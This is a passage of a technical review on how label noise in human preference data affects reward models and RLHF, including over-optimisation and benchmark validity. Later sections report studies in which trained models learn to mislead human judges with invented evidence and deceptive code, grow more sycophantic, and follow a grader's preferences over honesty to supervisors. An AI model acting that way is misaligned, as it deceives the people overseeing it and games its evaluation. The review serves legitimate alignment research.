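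|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the others, on the assumption that a model trained on 50% flips is guessing. Accuracy was much less sensitive than the margin, but it did fall. The test labels also hide some of the decline, because they contain errors of their own. If two raters who make mistakes equally often on every pair agree 63% of the time, each is wrong about a quarter of the time. Errors at that rate halve any difference in measured accuracy, so a fall of 4.5 points would really be about 9. (Wu puts the existing noise in the dataset at 10–15%, which would imply that raters agree 75–82% of the time.)

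Flipping labels changed the model's scores more than the drop in accuracy suggests. The model trained with 30% of labels flipped reversed the clean model's choice on 20.4% of test pairs. It switched from agreeing with the test label to disagreeing on about 12% of pairs, and from disagreeing to agreeing on about 8%, so accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points.

A developer can detect this corruption, but not easily. A statistical test comparing five clean models with five corrupted ones detected it when 10% of the labels were flipped. A test comparing one model of each kind detected it 64% of the time when 10% were flipped, and every time when 20% were. Both tests need a reference model trained on clean labels, which a developer with a noisy dataset doesn't have.

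Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n selection. A separate language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on unflipped labels also served as the "gold" judge. Selecting with this clean model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was essentially zero at 50%.

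The gold judge was trained on the original noisy labels, so the experiment measures how far corrupted models depart from an uncorrupted one, not from good answers. If raters in that dataset preferred longer answers, the gold judge probably scores them higher too. Wu also points out that the scores from every reward model rose as n grew, even for the one trained on 50% flips. Random scores would rise too, since the highest of 64 draws is on average higher than the highest of two.

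### Flips on close pairs

Real raters make more mistakes when the answers are close in quality, as any rater who weighs the answers at all will. In the three-day study of ChatGPT users, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that the expected label still favours the better answer if the chance of a flip depends only on how close the two answers are and always stays below one half. But close pairs become much harder to learn from. If answer A should win 55% of the time and coin tosses replace 40% of the labels, A wins 53% of the time, and a developer needs almost three times as many labels to detect the difference. A trained policy tends to produce answers of similar quality, so the reward model often has to compare close pairs.

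Wu's experiment suggests that wrong labels do more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. It flipped the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the lowest margins (the close pairs) or the 30% with the highest (the clear pairs). Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed 40% of the clean model's choices in the first case and 23% in the second.

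Wu's result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a clear pair has a win rate of 90% and a close pair has one of 55%. Reversing the labels turns 90% into 10% but 55% only into 45%, so flipping clear pairs should do far more harm. Wu says that close pairs drive a disproportionate share of learning, which is true while the labels are correct, because the loss gradient is largest where the model is unsure. But flipping a clear pair gives it an even larger gradient, in the wrong direction. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. It also doesn't simulate ordinary carelessness, because Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, while carelessness at worst makes a close pair's label random.

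### Errors that follow a feature

Noise is a more serious problem when it depends on what the answers look like. Suppose a shorter answer would win 57% of the time if raters always read both answers, but they stop reading on 20% of comparisons. If they choose at random on that 20%, the shorter answer will still win 56% of the time. If they choose the longer answer on the same 20%, the shorter one will win only 46% of the time, and the reward model will learn the wrong order however much data it gets.

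A bias towards whichever answer appears first does little harm compared with a length bias, because a developer can randomise the order of the answers. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that the order bias only adds variance when the order is random. A developer can't randomise length in the same way, because changing an answer's length also changes the answer.

Label flips may make a reward model rely more on length even when the flips are unrelated to length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. This rise probably results from limited training, since with unlimited data the balance between features should hardly change. Length is easy to learn, and noise first interferes with learning subtler qualities. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the rank correlation was 0.39, but the scores were so close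 together that their order meant little.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined which labels a reward model fails to learn. It compared an open model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on Anthropic's data. Training raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%, so it still contradicted 26% of the labels it had been trained on. The paper calls this remaining disagreement "alignment resistance".

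Some resistance to the labels is desirable, because under the normal model with 63% agreement, even a perfect model of the consensus would contradict 28% of single labels. The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of those where the reward model matched the label both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model contradicted the label both times. Many of the labels that the reward model contradicted may therefore have been mistakes. However, the two AI models could share a bias, and the comparison leaves out the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the answers.

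The reward model mostly learned what the developers wanted. Before training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise similar features. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. When another model rewrote a sample of the answers in a different style, with their meaning roughly intact, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a significant effect. If the rewrite made the preferred answer less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

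A reward model can rely on the wrong feature and still score well on a test if that feature predicts the right answer throughout the test data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show this with simulated robots whose true reward is known. One robot had to feed a patient. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned that moving the spoon backwards was good, and gave a higher reward to a position behind the patient's head than to one at the mouth. It still ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly.

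Noise made such errors worse. Tien and colleagues tried four kinds, including random flips of 10% of the labels, and found that the resulting policies did much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. Compared with rewards learned without noise, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the situations the policy later reached. Random flips should preserve the order of outcomes where there are enough comparisons, but nothing ensures a correct order where there are none. These reward models were tiny networks that took joint angles and distances as input, so the effect may not be the same size in language models.

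### How noisy public datasets are

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked five public datasets with Cleanlab, which automatically flags labels that contradict what a model predicts from the rest of the data.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
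| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | People | 47.8% |

These rates can't be compared with each other or with those in the flipping experiments. The checker assessed answers individually, and only the first three datasets score them that way. The other two contain only comparisons, so an excellent answer counts as rejected if the other answer was slightly better, and the checker can flag a correct label. If every flagged label were wrong, the 47.8% rate would mean that the Reddit preferences were close to pure noise.

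There are other signs that Anthropic's dataset is noisy. When Shen and colleagues flipped more of its labels, reward models trained on it lost confidence faster than most. They also found that its paired answers were much more alike than UltraFeedback's. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the Anthropic labels only 56.1% of the time.

A low rate doesn't guarantee good labels either, because a consistent error doesn't contradict the rest of the data. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

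### Which errors the remedies remove

Soft or graded labels keep detail that binary labels lose. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the share of people who prefer the first answer. If 80% prefer it, binary labels are 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can also choose "same", which counts as 0.5, 60% might choose 1 and 40% might choose 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

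Liu and colleagues prove that both kinds of label lead to the same loss with unlimited data, and that the finer labels tighten a standard bound on the error from limited data. Using finer labels therefore helps in a similar way to collecting more labels. This benefit depends on the labels being right on average, which they may not be if one rater uses "slightly better" where another would use "much better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data, so that developers don't have to guess how much a strong preference should count. Neither method removes a shared liking for long answers, which would produce graded labels that favour length.

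Noise-corrected losses undo the shrinkage. If random flips affect a known fraction ε of labels, training can replace the usual loss ℓ with

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(recorded label) − ε · ℓ(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the recorded label and the opposite label. On average, it equals the loss on the unflipped labels. When 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so each label has a much larger effect and the fit becomes less stable.

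Random flips preserve the order, so such a correction should mainly restore the size of the gaps. That can matter in direct preference optimisation, where the gaps determine how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 40% of Anthropic's labels and compared ordinary direct preference optimisation with a corrected version. Three people preferred the ordinary version's answers to those of the starting model in 62.6% of comparisons, and the corrected version's in 67.6%. With GPT-5 as the judge, the difference was nine points. The human comparison used only 100 prompts, so the improvement is plausible but its size is uncertain.

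Estimating the error rate ε is harder, because the same recorded win rate can result from a modest preference or from a stronger one with noisy labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine the rate, particularly when it varies between examples. Their method estimates a separate rate for each answer using a small set of clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. If those rates are right, the corrected loss is unbiased. Of these remedies, only this one could remove errors tied to a feature such as length, and it works only if the clean labels are free of those errors. Labels from repeated annotation by the same kind of rater would still contain them.

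The method also requires someone to decide what counts as noise. In one example, *CleanRM* supposes that an answer offering practical help is truly better than one offering empathy, and treats a rater who prefers the empathetic answer as a source of noise, though that rater may just want something different.

Filtering drops suspicious labels instead of correcting them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes a filter called SelectiveRM, which ignores labels that conflict with those of similar answers. After the researchers flipped some labels in the HelpSteer training data, the mean squared error on unaltered test data was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.070 with the best method they classed as statistical correction, and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. The filter works well on isolated mistakes because they conflict with the labels of similar answers. If most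 raters prefer long answers, those labels share the same error, and the filter may discard the labels of the few raters who checked the facts. The researchers acknowledge that their method may fail when noise mimics a systematic pattern.

Another drawback of filtering by agreement between raters is that it can change which qualities the reward model measures, as well as how much noise it contains. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced by far the worst model, but the best model came from a set with the natural mix of easy and hard pairs, not from the set with the highest agreement. Scores from the high-agreement model had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with their ratings of coherence. For the model trained on the natural mix, the correlations were 0.35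 and 0.54.

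## What happens when a policy is optimised against a noisy reward

Better labels and better training can raise corr(V, R), the correlation between a reward model's scores and the real worth of answers. How much the trained policy improves depends on that correlation and on how strongly training selects for high scores.

### How much of a high score is real

Put V and R on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the starting policy's answers to a prompt, and assume that they are jointly normal. Then

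V = corr(V, R) · R + remainder

where the remainder is independent of R. Choosing an answer by its score tells us nothing about the remainder, which still averages zero, so

expected V of the chosen answer = corr(V, R) × expected R of the chosen answer

The highest of 16 normal scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In the worked example, corr(V, R) was 0.43 for a reward model that copies single raters and 0.68 for one that pools many. Best-of-16 therefore raises true quality by an average of 0.76 standard deviations with the first model and 1.20 with the second. Matching the second model's gain with the first would take about 230 answers instead of 16.

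Test theory has had this result since the 1920s, when the psychologist Truman Kelley worked out how to estimate a person's true score from one test result:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

If a test has a reliability of 0.80 and an average of 100, the best estimate for someone who scored 130 is 124.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula for a score that equals an answer's worth plus independent noise. If the noise averages zero, their result is

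expected worth = average worth + (score − average score) × var(worth) / (var(worth) + var(noise))

The fraction at the end is the reliability of the score, and multiplying out gives Kelley's formula, which is exact if worth and noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues call the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

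The slope here is the reliability, not the correlation, because the score is in the same units as worth. Correlations of 0.43 and 0.68 mean reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.46. With the weaker reward model, best-of-16 would appear to improve answers by 4.1 standard deviations of V, but only 18% of that gain would be real. With the stronger one, the apparent gain would be 2.6 standard deviations, of which 46% would be real.

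Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. With normal scores, the optimal policy's weighting by exp(R/β) raises the average score by 1/β at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²), so

expected V = corr(V, R) × √(2 · KL)

A weak reward model gives a smaller gain for the same divergence. But under this statistical model, harder selection always produces better answers as long as reward correlates positively with true quality.

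### True quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues tested this using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judgement, because enough human labels would have cost too much. They treated its output as the truth and called it the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

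The labelled winner was always the answer that the gold model scored higher, so these labels contained no rater noise. Anything that went wrong came from the step between the labels and R.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

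reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants for each proxy. The term a·d is the steady gain that Kelley's formula predicts, and the term with b is the departure from it. For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

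One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34. (Single prompts don't follow the curve closely. The best of 30,000 answers, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.)

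Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

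They also used the formula to estimate the value of collecting new labels during training. If a developer refits the reward model k times at equal distances, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. The benefit grows slowly, since going from one fit to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same kind of design, with a large reward model as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimising the proxy without a penalty cut the true score from the starting policy's 16.37 to 9.16. They had planned to find the best achievable result by training another policy directly on the large reward model, but found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too. A gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since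 any gap between the gold score and what people want would add to the problem.

### Why the prediction fails

The normal model assumes that the relationship between V and R is the same at every score. A more general rule doesn't need that assumption. For the optimal policy, let t = 1/β be the strength of optimisation. Then

rate of change of average V as t increases = covariance of V and R among the current policy's answers

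At t = 0, this is the covariance a developer could measure before training. As t increases, the policy produces different answers, and the covariance among those answers can shrink or become negative. Quality falls when the covariance is negative.

One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as with financial returns. If errors have heavier tails than worth does, an extremely high score probably comes from one enormous error on an ordinary answer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how stricter selection affects the goal when the error is independent of it.

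| Goal | Error | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

When errors follow a power law, even a very good measure is safe only for light selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule under which a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.90 is safe only for picking the top 49% of options, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

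A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 once in 300 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 5 with a KL divergence of 0.05. If scores were normally distributed with the same variance, a gain of 5 would require a divergence of about 17.

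But heavy tails probably don't explain the experiments. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score extremely highly on one of the models. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit. They therefore suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on true quality, though they can't rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

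Correlation between error and worth isn't enough by itself to cause a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to correlated errors. The slope becomes

(var(V) + cov(V, error)) / (var(V) + var(error) + 2·cov(V, error))

This is the covariance of V and R divided by the variance of R, so it is negative only if V and R were negatively correlated from the start. A developer who has measured corr(V, R) has already accounted for this kind of dependence.

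Optimising against a noisy reward does damage when the spread or tail of the errors depends on an answer's true worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a case where worse answers get larger, heavy-tailed errors, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, where the goal falls without limit although the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal. Checking that a reward model's errors average zero and have a constant spread would not reveal this problem.

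Quality can also fall with light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, worth is standard normal, and the score is perfect except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, which get a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of worth. But middling answers now get most of the top scores. As the threshold for the score rises, the expected worth of the answers above it peaks at about 0.7, falls to about 0.3, and then creeps up towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the final limit as 0, but the better of the middling answers eventually dominate.)

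Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving the answer.

An extension of the worked example shows how little warning a developer may get. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that puts its score five standard deviations above average, although its worth is two standard deviations below average. The other 999 follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.68. The overall correlation is still 0.66, and a test on 500 answers would probably include no tricks.

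| Answers drawn | Gain in V without the trick | Gain in V with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 64 | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| 200 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | −0.45 |

The chosen answer contains the trick 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000. A reward model can therefore pass every test on ordinary answers and work well when selecting from a few draws, but fail when selecting from many.

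### What the starting correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under the starting policy, and prove a lower bound that holds for errors of any shape. With both gains in starting standard deviations,

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in R − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It equals the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers, minus 1.

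The bound follows from writing R as r·V + √(1 − r²)·u, where u is uncorrelated with V and has a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. Training can shift the average of u by at most √χ². In the worst case, this shift accounts for as much of the gain in R as possible, and the rest comes from V.

For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, so we can apply the bound to the worked example.

| Answers drawn | Gain in R | Gain in V, normal model, r = 0.68 | Guaranteed, r = 0.68 | Gain in V, normal model, r = 0.43 | Guaranteed, r = 0.43 |
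|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.20 | −0.31 | 0.76 | −1.55 |

The bound guarantees an improvement up to best-of-10 with the stronger reward model and up to best-of-4 with the weaker one. Beyond that, the correlation alone can't rule out a loss. A loss may be unlikely, since the bound describes the worst relationship between V and R that the correlation permits. Using the bound requires a correlation with V itself, but developers usually have only correlations with raters' labels.

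Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that penalises √χ² instead of KL divergence. The KL penalty on an answer grows with the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after training and its probability before, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is only 6.9. χ² therefore penalises answers that the starting policy would almost never give much more heavily than KL does.

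In the language-model experiment, the best KL penalty raised the true score from 16.37 to 16.81, and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Both prevented the collapse to 9.16, a loss much larger than either gain.

### Training can make raters less accurate

The correlation between V and C also depends on the answers that raters see. If the raters have a weakness, training can produce more answers that exploit it.

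Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens when raters like answers that agree with the user. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that endorse a user's false belief. Under the optimal policy, that share changes by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(R/β) for answers that endorse the belief and answers that correct it, and Z is the average for all answers. If optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average score.

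A modest bias in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose that 20% of answers endorse the false belief and score 0.5 higher on average than the rest, and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.5 means raters prefer the endorsing answer 62% of the time. The share of endorsing answers rises from 20% to 29% with β = 1, and to 97% with β = 0.1.

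Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, a difference that an average over all prompts would hide.

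They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on answers that agree with the user. The penalty relies on an automatic detector of agreement, which would become another noisy measure for training to exploit.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured how training affects human judgement. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, with an argument for each answer, and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training. The 35 judges for the questions had three minutes per answer, and the 10 for the programs had ten minutes. Judges earned more when they were right.

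For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of the same task and one on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, where they had too few human judgements, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the judges, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
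|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

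The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and more often passed the judges' tests despite being wrong. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a judge had written but 26.8% of the full tests, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full tests.

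When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and the number of wrong answers that judges approved rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the numbers may not carry over to other settings. But short reading times are common when people compare chatbot answers.

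This limits how much refitting the reward model can help. New labels on the policy's latest answers bring R closer to C, but if training has made raters easier to mislead, C has moved further from V.

### Policies that follow the grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Newer models sometimes reason explicitly about how a grader, the process that scores their outputs, will score them. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that does what they intend, so measuring corr(V, R) in those cases can't distinguish the two.

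In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to test whether a model follows its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and company leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer completing tasks. If the copies then differ in the direction the grader would reward, the model is following its beliefs about the grader.

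They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
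| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on coding style, although the trend varied in strength. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers instead, behaviour changed comparatively little over training. In a separate test, training an open model to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

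These were not released models, and their graders were not necessarily models of human preferences. The results still matter for preference learning because they show that a policy's answers can depend on what it believes about the measurement. A high correlation among graded answers may therefore be weak evidence about answers that the policy expects to go ungraded or to be judged by a different grader.

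Reward-seeking can spread even if no one rewards it directly. Under the Price equation from evolutionary biology, selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If an answer's fitness is exp(R/β), this gives the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulated policy, with a reward that depended only on an action's quality. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common if it tended to occur in good actions and less common if it tended to occur in bad ones. The trait couldn't spread if no action had it to begin with.

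Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as training continues, because tracking a grader's preferences scores well in many environments, while a trick for one kind of coding test helps only on that test. This could undermine a standard remedy for a flawed proxy, which is to add training tasks where the proxy and the real goal favour different behaviour. The researchers point out that a policy that correctly predicts its grader will score well on those tasks too.

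## How well reward-model accuracy predicts the trained policy

Training a policy to test a reward model is slow and expensive, so developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Several groups have measured how well this accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance. The equivalent for an entrance exam is its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they do later.

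### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same 105,000 or so pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the "true" reward, and calculated

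true reward gained by optimising the proxy / true reward gained by optimising the truth

A value of 1 means the proxy did as well as the truth, and 0 means that optimising it achieved nothing.

| How well accuracy predicts this ratio | Best-of-1,280 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pairs of proxies in the right order | 83% | 73% |

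The last row is calculated from Kendall's tau, another published coefficient, ignoring ties. Accuracy is clearly informative, but a developer who picks the more accurate of two reward models for reinforcement learning would get the worse policy about a quarter of the time. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes gave very different policies. With one model as the truth, harder selection almost never lowered the true reward, but with another it lowered the true reward for nearly every proxy.

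Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions only slightly, raising the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning.

Every "true" reward in this experiment was synthetic. All ten models started from the same language model and learned from the same pairs, so the "true" reward, like Wu's gold judge, would share any bias in those pairs. The experiment tests whether accuracy reveals damage from random label noise, but not whether it reveals that a reward model misrepresents what people want. The 90 combinations also come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

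### Tests with real reward models

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models they had trained themselves alongside ones that developers use. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests.

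Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. The researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with direct preference optimisation.

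The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Results dropped sharply if the two had started from different models, or if the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped for this reason. Even two descendants of the Llama 3.1 base model counted as a mismatch if their later training differed. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

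They also report each run's best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would get its peak score. Their results therefore give little evidence about whether accuracy predicts over-optimisation.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena without identifying them and collected 12,190 votes from people. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 earlier human preferences from the same site. They found that the reward models' accuracy on those preferences predicted the new votes better than the other measures they tried on the same data, with a correlation of 0.77.

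With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the top-scoring measure probably looks better than it is. They used direct preference optimisation, in which the reward model only labels pairs in advance, and they caution that the reward model may do more harm in reinforcement learning.

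Their results show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy. A rule that favours the longer answer was 59.8% accurate, more accurate than three of the nine reward models. Yet one of those three, at 59.1%, produced the fourth-best policy. Training with four of the nine did not improve the policy.

### The spread of the scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. The covariance of V and R, which sets how fast optimisation improves the policy, is

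corr(V, R) × SD(V) × SD(R)

Suppose one reward model correlates with worth at 0.80 but gives the policy's answers nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another correlates at 0.50, but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The less accurate model initially improves the policy about three times as fast (0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08).

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general result for policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. If a reward model gives similar scores to the starting policy's answers, both those scores and the true reward rise slowly during training. So a more accurate reward model doesn't always improve the policy faster. Since the spread of the scores depends on which answers the policy gives, different starting policies can need different reward models.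 This may partly explain why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

The proof covers how fast a policy trains, not how good it eventually becomes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can fix a spread that is too narrow on every prompt, but it can't fix a spread that is wide on some prompts and narrow on others.

### Agreeing about prompts or about answers

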